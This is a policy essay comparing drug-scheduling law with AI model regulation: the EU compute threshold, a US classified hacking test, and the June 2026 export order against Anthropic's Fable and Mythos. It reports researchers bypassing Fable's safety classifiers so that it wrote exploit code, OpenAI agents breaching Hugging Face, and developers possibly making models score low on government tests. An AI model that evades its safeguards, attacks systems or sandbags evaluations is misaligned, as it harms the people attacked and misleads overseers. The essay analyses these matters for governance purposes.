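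Legislators can instead define a chemical family, usually as a core structure plus a set of permitted changes to it. Congress controlled a group of cannabis-like synthetic drugs in 2012 and, temporarily at first, a broad class of fentanyl relatives in 2020. A family definition can cover molecules that nobody has made yet, but it can also cover harmless ones, because chemical relatives don't always have the same effects. In 1985 the US government temporarily controlled benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) later found to be "essentially inactive, with no evidence of abuse potential". An overly broad definition also hampers medicine, since Americans can handle drugs in the strictest schedule only in federally approved research.

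The remaining method is to cover anything similar enough to a listed drug. US law treats an unlisted chemical as a drug in the strictest schedule if someone intends it for human consumption and it is "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs. The Congressional Research Service describes similar structure and similar effect as alternatives, though courts have mostly required both. This method is hard to evade but vague, since no measurement settles how similar a chemical must be. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the rule was too vague to be constitutional, but the maker of a new chemical may still not know whether the rule covers it until a court decides.

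### The same methods applied to AI

Each method has a rough counterpart in AI law.

| Method | For drugs | For AI | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item | 2-MMC | A particular model, such as Mythos 5 | A small change produces a new model |
| Define a family | Fentanyl and its relatives | Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing | It includes harmless models and misses efficient ones |
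| Cover similar structure | The first half of the US similarity test | Any model built much like a listed one | Models with almost the same design can differ greatly in ability |
| Cover similar effect | The second half of the US similarity test | Any model that matches the best ones or passes a capability test | The result depends on the test and who runs it |

A government can name a model when it wants to act immediately against a specific product, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Naming a model does little to restrict it if its weights are open, because anyone can modify and rename it.

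The EU has had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If an open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, someone else would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it before the rule applied. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule spares thousands of small businesses pointless paperwork, but a person who makes a model more dangerous may have no duties under this part of the law. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

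Training computation is the closest thing AI has to a chemical family. Officials can calculate it without running the model, and it says something about what the model can probably do, much as a molecule's core structure says something about its likely effects. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would need about

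6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the model would be over it. Nobody would expect the last two trillion tokens to turn a safe model into a dangerous one. The threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine, but it is poor evidence of danger.

### How the EU classifies a model

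The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as a systemic-risk model, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice may arrive before the model is finished, whereas clandestine laboratories don't tell drug agencies what they are about to make.

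The company can include an argument that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to the FAQ, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the company it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a company can't buy time by filing a hopeless case. This right of rebuttal solves much of the overbreadth problem, and a similar right in drug control would help chemists who work with inactive relatives of fentanyl.

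The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's abilities or its effect on the market and the public are "equivalent" to those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results and the number of users. "Equivalent" is about as vague as "substantially similar", but the consequences are milder because a developer receives a decision about a named model and can then comply, whereas a chemical's maker may not find out whether the chemical is covered until a criminal trial.

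Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's official pages on these rules do not show that it has published one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement and described the Commission's scientific panel, complaint tool and whistleblower channel. The Commission also published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The announcement mentioned neither a list of systemic-risk models nor any designation. Some automated legal websites have reported that the Commission has designated a model, but these reports should not be relied on without official confirmation.

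The missing list makes the law harder to use. A hospital that wants to buy an AI service can't look up whether the stricter duties apply to the underlying model. An employee can't easily tell whether a colleague's decision to skip a safety test broke the law. Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation, but companies often keep the necessary figures secret. Even a complete list would need dates beside the names, since providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

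### A threshold that ages in two directions

The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold includes more and more ordinary models. At the same time, better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computing, so the threshold also misses more of the capable ones. Suppose methods improve enough to halve the computing needed each year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take

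10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

in 2026, well below the line. Raising the threshold would solve the first problem and worsen the second, and lowering it would do the opposite.

The Commission has the legal power to improve on the computing threshold, because Article 51, which Prighter reproduces in full, lets it add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the threshold. It could keep the threshold as a first filter and specify which test results would also bring in a model below it. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, has already organised six expert reports on classifying models, including one on training thresholds. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 prioritised a review of the computing threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic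 risk. That looks like the wrong order, because a new threshold will become outdated as the old one did.

One reason to change the threshold rarely is that a company planning a large training run wants to know which rules will apply when the run ends. That would be difficult if the threshold moved every few months. Regular reviews on fixed dates would help.

### The American test

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on measuring what a model can do. The White House order, issued in June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold, and it put the NSA in charge of the test. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

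A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access and help choose the trusted partners who get the model next. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The test is narrow, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not be expected to do well on it. Capability tests generally have this limit because each detects only what its designers thought to look for. A computing threshold, by contrast, picks up large models of every kind.

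Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework for companies was ready by the deadline, but the White House would not release it. The order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said that a document being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access for the company's own employees.

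Even the companies at the briefings had trouble learning what they were supposed to do. They could not scan or photograph the final document, so they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One person said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, listed the unanswered questions. These included which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments.

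### Public rules and secret ones

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides coverage | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | A classified test of hacking ability |
| Clarity | A public number, plus a vague standard for smaller models | Companies have to ask |
| Adaptability | A delegated act changes the threshold, and a designation adds one model | Officials can change the test and threshold privately |
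| Secrecy | The criteria are public, but the list seems not to be | The test, threshold and framework are all unpublished |
| Open-weight models | Included | Excluded |
| Appeal | Rebuttal with the notification, and reassessment of designations after six months | No published procedure |

It makes sense to keep the questions on a hacking test secret. If the NSA published them, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Agencies can also change a private threshold quickly. The law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), suggests that the order directs agencies to "maintain" the test so that it can keep up with the most advanced models.

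Keeping the framework secret is much harder to justify. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Semafor also reports that some people in the industry fear companies that haven't been briefed won't volunteer because they don't know enough about the scheme. A warning system especially needs to hear from developers that have surprisingly good models but no contacts in Washington.

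Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the questions secret. The government could announce that the list covers any model that can break into a stated share of well-defended programs under stated conditions, without disclosing which programs it uses. Companies could then build a practice test to get a fair idea of whether their models would be covered.

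The two schemes differ most on appeal. A company in the EU can contest its classification when it notifies the Commission, and can ask for a designation to be reconsidered later. The American order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. This limit is routine in executive orders, but here no published procedure makes up for it. US drug law offers far more protection. Before the DEA permanently lists a drug through its ordinary procedure, it must get a scientific evaluation from the health department, take comments and offer a hearing. If the health department recommends against control, the DEA can't list the drug. A court can review the DEA's final decision. Drug scheduling needs stronger safeguards because it can send people to prison, whereas a company that disagrees with the NSA can in theory decline to take part.

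In practice a company may not feel free to decline. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that seldom agrees with the progressive Center for American Progress, also called it a "de facto licensing regime", in remarks to Semafor. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with GPT-5.6, so one launch doesn't prove the company felt threatened. But if a company does face consequences for refusing, it needs clear criteria and a way to challenge them even more. Conner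 wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

### Can developers escape the list?

Drug producers escape bans easily because a new molecule costs them little and their customers may not notice the difference. An AI developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a threshold usually gets a worse product. The forecast that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ operations suggests that many developers would rather accept the rules than use less computing power. There appears to be no well-documented case of a company keeping a model just under the threshold to avoid the rules. Such a case would be hard to recognise, though, because smaller models are also cheaper to run, and a company could honestly give that as its reason.

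Dividing training into stages wouldn't keep a model below the EU's threshold, because the Act counts cumulative computation and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total. Dividing a product among several models might. Three specialised models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ in total, but none would cross the threshold alone. The Commission could try to designate each model individually if it recognised how capable they were together.

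A developer could also use less computing power to train a model and more to run it. Computing power used to run a model doesn't count toward the EU threshold, but McFadyen and colleagues found that it can greatly improve the model's results, especially at hacking. Even companies that aren't trying to evade the threshold have good commercial reasons to let models think for longer, and the threshold becomes less informative as they do.

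Developers can also derive a capable small model from a large one. The Commission's guidelines partly anticipate this. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, a smaller or more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test. The Act's basic duties therefore still apply to the variant, though not necessarily the stricter ones for systemic risk.

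Developers can evade capability tests in other ways. A developer that wants a low score can test its model with a poor setup, and OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 showed how much two settings can affect a score. The developer could also train the model to do badly on tasks that look like a government hacking test. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder, but a poor setup can still lower the score unless the government's own testers look for the best settings.

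The American framework has a simpler gap. It excludes open models, so a developer could take a model out of the scheme by publishing its parameters. Few companies would give away their best product to avoid a 30-day review, but the exclusion still exempts the models for which mistakes are much harder to correct. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy points out that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models, since their makers have no reason to volunteer. That is true of a voluntary American review, but the EU applies its stricter rules to open-weight systemic-risk models on its market wherever the developer is based.

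The Congressional Research Service adds that narrow criteria could leave gaps in the American scheme even if every major developer took part. Combining methods would close some of these gaps. Regulators could use a computing threshold to decide which developers must submit to testing, and test results to decide which models carry further duties. They would also need the power to designate exceptions. A company that kept its training run small would then still face designation if its model was good at hacking, while one with a huge but harmless model could use its test results to avoid the further duties. The EU's rules already have most of the parts for this but lack an agreed set of tests.

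### Listing something that most people use lawfully

People use the same AI model to write letters and check computer code, and occasionally to attack banks. A ban modelled on the one for cychlorphine would stop all of these uses.

Drug law's treatment of ordinary chemicals is a better precedent. The United States keeps separate lists of chemicals that people use to make illegal drugs, including iodine, which is used to make methamphetamine, and acetone, a common solvent. Selling these chemicals is legal, but sellers have to record transactions, report them to regulators and respect limits on sales to a single buyer. It is a crime to possess or distribute a listed chemical knowing that someone will use it to make an illegal drug.

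The EU's rules for systemic-risk models work in much the same way. Classification obliges the provider to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't take the model off the market. In serious cases the Commission can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

Some duties could attach to particular transactions, as they do under the chemical lists. A developer might have to check the identity of customers who want a version of a model without safeguards against hacking, keep records of how they use it and report suspicious patterns. Someone who wants help with a letter would not be affected. Anthropic already separates its customers in roughly this way by offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations. A legal duty would prevent less careful competitors from winning customers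 by skipping these checks.

Even light duties take time. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months. If the US government had used its full 30 days on each, the models would have spent up to 90 days in total under review, and the company's own staff would have had limited access to them during that time. That is tolerable for a model that can break into power companies, but reviewing tens of ordinary models because they exceed an old threshold would be a poor use of testers' time.

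### Getting off the list

Officials find it easier to add things to a list than to remove them. US law lets any interested party petition the DEA to move a drug to a different schedule or remove it from the schedules, and Congress can make either change by statute. Legally, a temporary listing ends by itself. The controls on benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl expired in 1986, but the government did not correct its published regulations until 2010. Some states still control both substances, although the DEA considers them practically inactive.

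An AI list would go out of date much faster. The EU allows the provider of a designated model to request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal, if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 provides no such review for a model that came under the rules by crossing the computing threshold. Its provider can argue against the classification in the original notification. The total computation used to train a model never falls, so a model that was among the best in 2025 could remain above the threshold in 2030, when it might be far behind newer models. The Commission could release it by raising the threshold, but that would also release every other model between the old and new thresholds.

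A model can still be dangerous after newer models surpass it, just as heroin remains a controlled drug even though fentanyl is stronger. But the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the American framework refers to the state of the art. Under either approach, a model that can break into hospital networks could stop qualifying because newer models do it better. By then there may be many such models, some of them free to download, and hospitals may be in more danger than when there was only one.

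Comparing models with the frontier is a sensible way to decide where to look for new dangers, but the decision to remove a model from the list should depend on whether it can still do the harm that put it there. A hacking model might qualify for removal once software makers had fixed the kinds of flaw it could exploit and testers had confirmed that it now failed. To stop old entries from piling up, each could expire after a year unless an institute repeated the test and found the danger remained. Renewing the entry for an open-weight model would do little to control existing copies, but the people running hospital networks would learn from it that they still had to defend against the model.

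## Control before assessment: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Listing takes time, whichever method legislators choose. If a new opioid is killing people now, or criminals are using a new model to break into banks, officials may want to restrict it first and assess it afterwards. US drug law has allowed this since 1984. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to do something similar to two AI models.

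### Emergency control of drugs

Adding a drug to the US schedules or removing one is ordinarily slow. The Congressional Research Service cites a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs documented an average wait of about nine years for a decision on a petition to reclassify a drug. The EU has cut its scientific steps to a few weeks each but still completes them before it lists a drug, whereas the US can list a drug before completing its assessment.

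*Title 21* of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General temporarily put a substance in the strictest schedule if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". In practice the DEA uses this power, and it must weigh eight factors for an ordinary listing but only three for a temporary one: the history and current pattern of abuse; how widespread, lasting and serious the abuse is; and the risk to public health. It can postpone questions that need laboratory research, such as how the drug acts on the body and whether people become dependent on it.

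Before issuing the order, the DEA must publish its intention and grounds and wait 30 days. It must also notify the health department and consider any comments the department makes, though here the department has no veto. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year if it has started the process for permanent control. A court can't review the order directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge it at a criminal trial.

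The argument for this power is that people may die while scientists study a drug, and that a mistaken order will lapse, as the one on benzylfentanyl did in 1986. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the DEA brought benzylfentanyl back under lighter rules in 2020 by adding it to the list of chemicals used to make illegal drugs, because it is an ingredient of fentanyl.

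### The order that didn't expire

By early 2018 the DEA had temporarily listed 17 relatives of fentanyl, and chemists kept making new ones. On 6 February it listed the rest as a class, covering any unlisted molecule that differed from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. The order was due to last two years, but Congress had extended it ten times by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Congress made the class-wide control permanent that July.

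The full scientific review never took place. Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* quotes a health official who said the Food and Drug Administration "was not asked for, and did not produce" an analysis of the class. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021), a coalition of groups had already objected that the approach had no scientific basis.

The results of the class-wide order are hard to judge. Police told the GAO that it had made inventing new fentanyls less attractive. The GAO found that law enforcement came across fewer relatives of fentanyl that the DEA hadn't listed individually, but it did not establish the cause. Courts hardly used the order at first, sentencing three people in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 for trafficking substances it covered, compared with 1,918 for fentanyl itself. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied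 to study the class, though researchers complained about how long approval took.

Congress renewed the order openly and could have let it lapse, so the order didn't continue simply because an agency wanted to keep its powers. The time limit was supposed to force a proper assessment, but it failed because each renewal required only another vote.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix flaws in important software, while Fable went on general sale. Fable's stronger safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

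Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a way to get past some of the safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, but the government found out almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

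The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

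At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including those on its own staff. It could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser speaking for the administration's side, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fortune (2026), he also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act, and other officials called the order a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

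Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

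These two worries need different remedies. A better filter on Fable would deal with the bypass but not with a foreign company that already had Mythos. The letter gave no details of the danger, so the public couldn't tell which worry had led to the order.

### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company thought no developer could prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

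Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Later tests supported Anthropic's account of the bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also write the code to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, though anyone with the report could repeat them. *Redeploying Fable 5* also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

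If Anthropic is right, the order denied attackers very little, since they could have done the same things with a Chinese model that no American export order could withdraw. The government's best reply is that only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public, so even a small gap in them deserved urgent attention. That would justify immediate tests and perhaps a pause of a few days. It is a weaker reason to keep Fable off the market for more than two weeks, because Anthropic had already compared the finding with other models by the evening of the order.

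### How the order ended

Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June. According to Tech Policy Press, its letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the named organisations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

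Fable came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An older model answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

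Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was a striking word, because Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed compulsory licensing four weeks earlier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato also dislikes formal licensing, but argued that the disguised kind was in some ways worse, noting that a medicines regulator at least has to give technical grounds and follow an established process.

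### Was it an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

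Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China. It is hard to see how that rule applies to civilian users elsewhere, such as a student in Paris. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

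Even if the government could control the models, giving someone access to them may not count as exporting them. A user receives a model's answers but never its parameters, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. Foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, and Commerce could argue that this makes access an export. But the same rules don't treat releasing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

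Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority for the order plausible, particularly over the models' parameters and perhaps over dangerous answers. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

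### What a drug order would have required

| | Temporary drug scheduling | The order on Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | An imminent hazard to public safety, judged on three factors | National security, with no published standard for when a model is too dangerous |
| Published reasons | Yes, 30 days in advance | None with the order |
| Evidence | Abuse, trafficking and risk to health | A company's test report, which the government described to Anthropic verbally |
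| Time limit | Two years, or three if permanent proceedings are under way | None announced; the order lasted 18 days |
| Appeal | No direct court review, but a defendant can challenge the order at trial | No published procedure, so Anthropic negotiated in private |
| Lawful users | Approved researchers can still work with the drug | Every customer lost both models |

Better procedure would have prevented several of the problems. Anthropic had a few hours, at most, to respond to evidence it hadn't seen in writing. Officials didn't explain in the order what would get it lifted. They reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which made people wonder whether they were punishing Anthropic. Earlier that year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or conduct mass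 surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. His denial would have been easier to believe if the government had published its reasons and applied the same test to every company.

The government shouldn't copy the whole drug procedure, though. If a bypass gave the public Mythos's hacking abilities, announcing it 30 days before acting would invite criminals to use it. The government could instead give the developer its reasons in writing on the first day and publish a summary once the bypass no longer worked.

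Anthropic also couldn't check its users' nationalities in an afternoon, since it serves people all over the world through the same online systems. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned business customers that Fable might be running inside their sales software or coding tools, where foreign employees could use it without knowing. If every model has some narrow bypass, a rule against bypasses would also ban them all.

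The government was also partly responsible for the problem with nationality. Export law distinguishes people by citizenship, but an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. An order to block all hacking-related requests to Fable until testers had finished would have fitted the danger better. Customers would not have had to prove their citizenship, and most could have kept using the model for other work.

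An emergency order on a closed model can last much less than two years, because the developer can act on it quickly. Anthropic switched both models off within hours and restored Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. An order would achieve far less against an open-weight model.

### Proposals for an emergency power

OpenAI soon limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, also without a published order. Congress has begun to consider emergency powers for AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let CISA, the cybersecurity agency, order frontier companies to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece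 expressing doubt that the problem is so simple.

Such a switch would be most useful against a runaway agent inside a company. It would have added little in June, because Anthropic could already turn Fable off. The dispute was about when the government may demand a shutdown and what evidence it needs. The House bill on remote access wouldn't settle that question either, since it concerns which transactions export law covers.

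Amodei had suggested part of an answer days before the order, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government that used it should have its own testers do the scoring.

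An emergency law could combine such a scale with a short time limit. An order might last 14 days, and the government could renew it only if CAISI found that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get from other available models. The order on Fable would then have expired on 26 June unless CAISI had found such an advantage. Renewal should depend on a new finding because Congress extended the fentanyl order ten times, and the deadlines alone didn't produce one.

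## Whether a warning comes in time, and who can act on it

An emergency order can stop a closed model within hours, but not an equally capable one that hackers have already downloaded. Officials who want to control a dangerous capability, or help people defend against it, should therefore finish before an open-weight model acquires it. The time they have to spare is

useful warning time = time to spread − (time to detect + assess + decide + carry out the decision)

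The time to spread runs from the day a capability first appears in any model to the day it becomes freely available. If the response takes longer than that, anyone who wants the capability can already have it.

### How quickly capabilities spread

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier on 3 December. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached 93 days earlier.

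For a warning, 64 days is the better figure, because Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The other 29 days came after publication. The gap varies a lot between releases. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months. The research group Epoch AI had combined the results of several hacking tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The six to seven months is the time between those two releases and October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

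The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared release dates instead. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated network attack, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

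AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later gave a more direct measurement by comparing the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's parameters came out. The open-weight model was therefore 148 days behind in hacking, compared with 64 days in general ability.

Part of that difference may be deliberate. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the parameters. If that reduction accounts for some of the extra time, the next company may not make the same choice, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to reverse the reduction.

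The estimates could be too long or too short. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can leak into training data and raise a model's score, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

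All these estimates also begin when a company releases a closed model, though the company may have had the capability for months by then. A government gets those extra months of warning only if the company tells it about the capability before release.

### Could the drug procedure finish in time?

Suppose the EU put a new AI capability through its procedure for new drugs, and somebody reported the capability the day it appeared. The legal limits allow five weeks for an initial report, two for the Commission to request a risk assessment, and six for the assessment, a total of 91 days. The Commission must then decide, and member states must change their laws. For these later steps, the table uses the dates of the 2-MMC case. The table also converts six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking, to 200 days.

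| Steps completed | Days needed | Days left if spread takes 93 days | Days left if spread takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, at the legal limits | 91 | 2 | 109 |
| Commission's decision, as with 2-MMC | 228 | −135 | −28 |
| Deadline for national law, as with 2-MMC | 499 | −406 | −299 |
| A fast procedure for AI (illustrative) | 72 | 21 | 128 |

A ban that followed the drug timetable would arrive almost ten months too late for hacking and more than thirteen months too late for general ability, even if detection were instant. For cychlorphine, 194 days passed between the seizure and the formal notification. A similar delay would use up nearly all of the 200 days before anyone had started an assessment.

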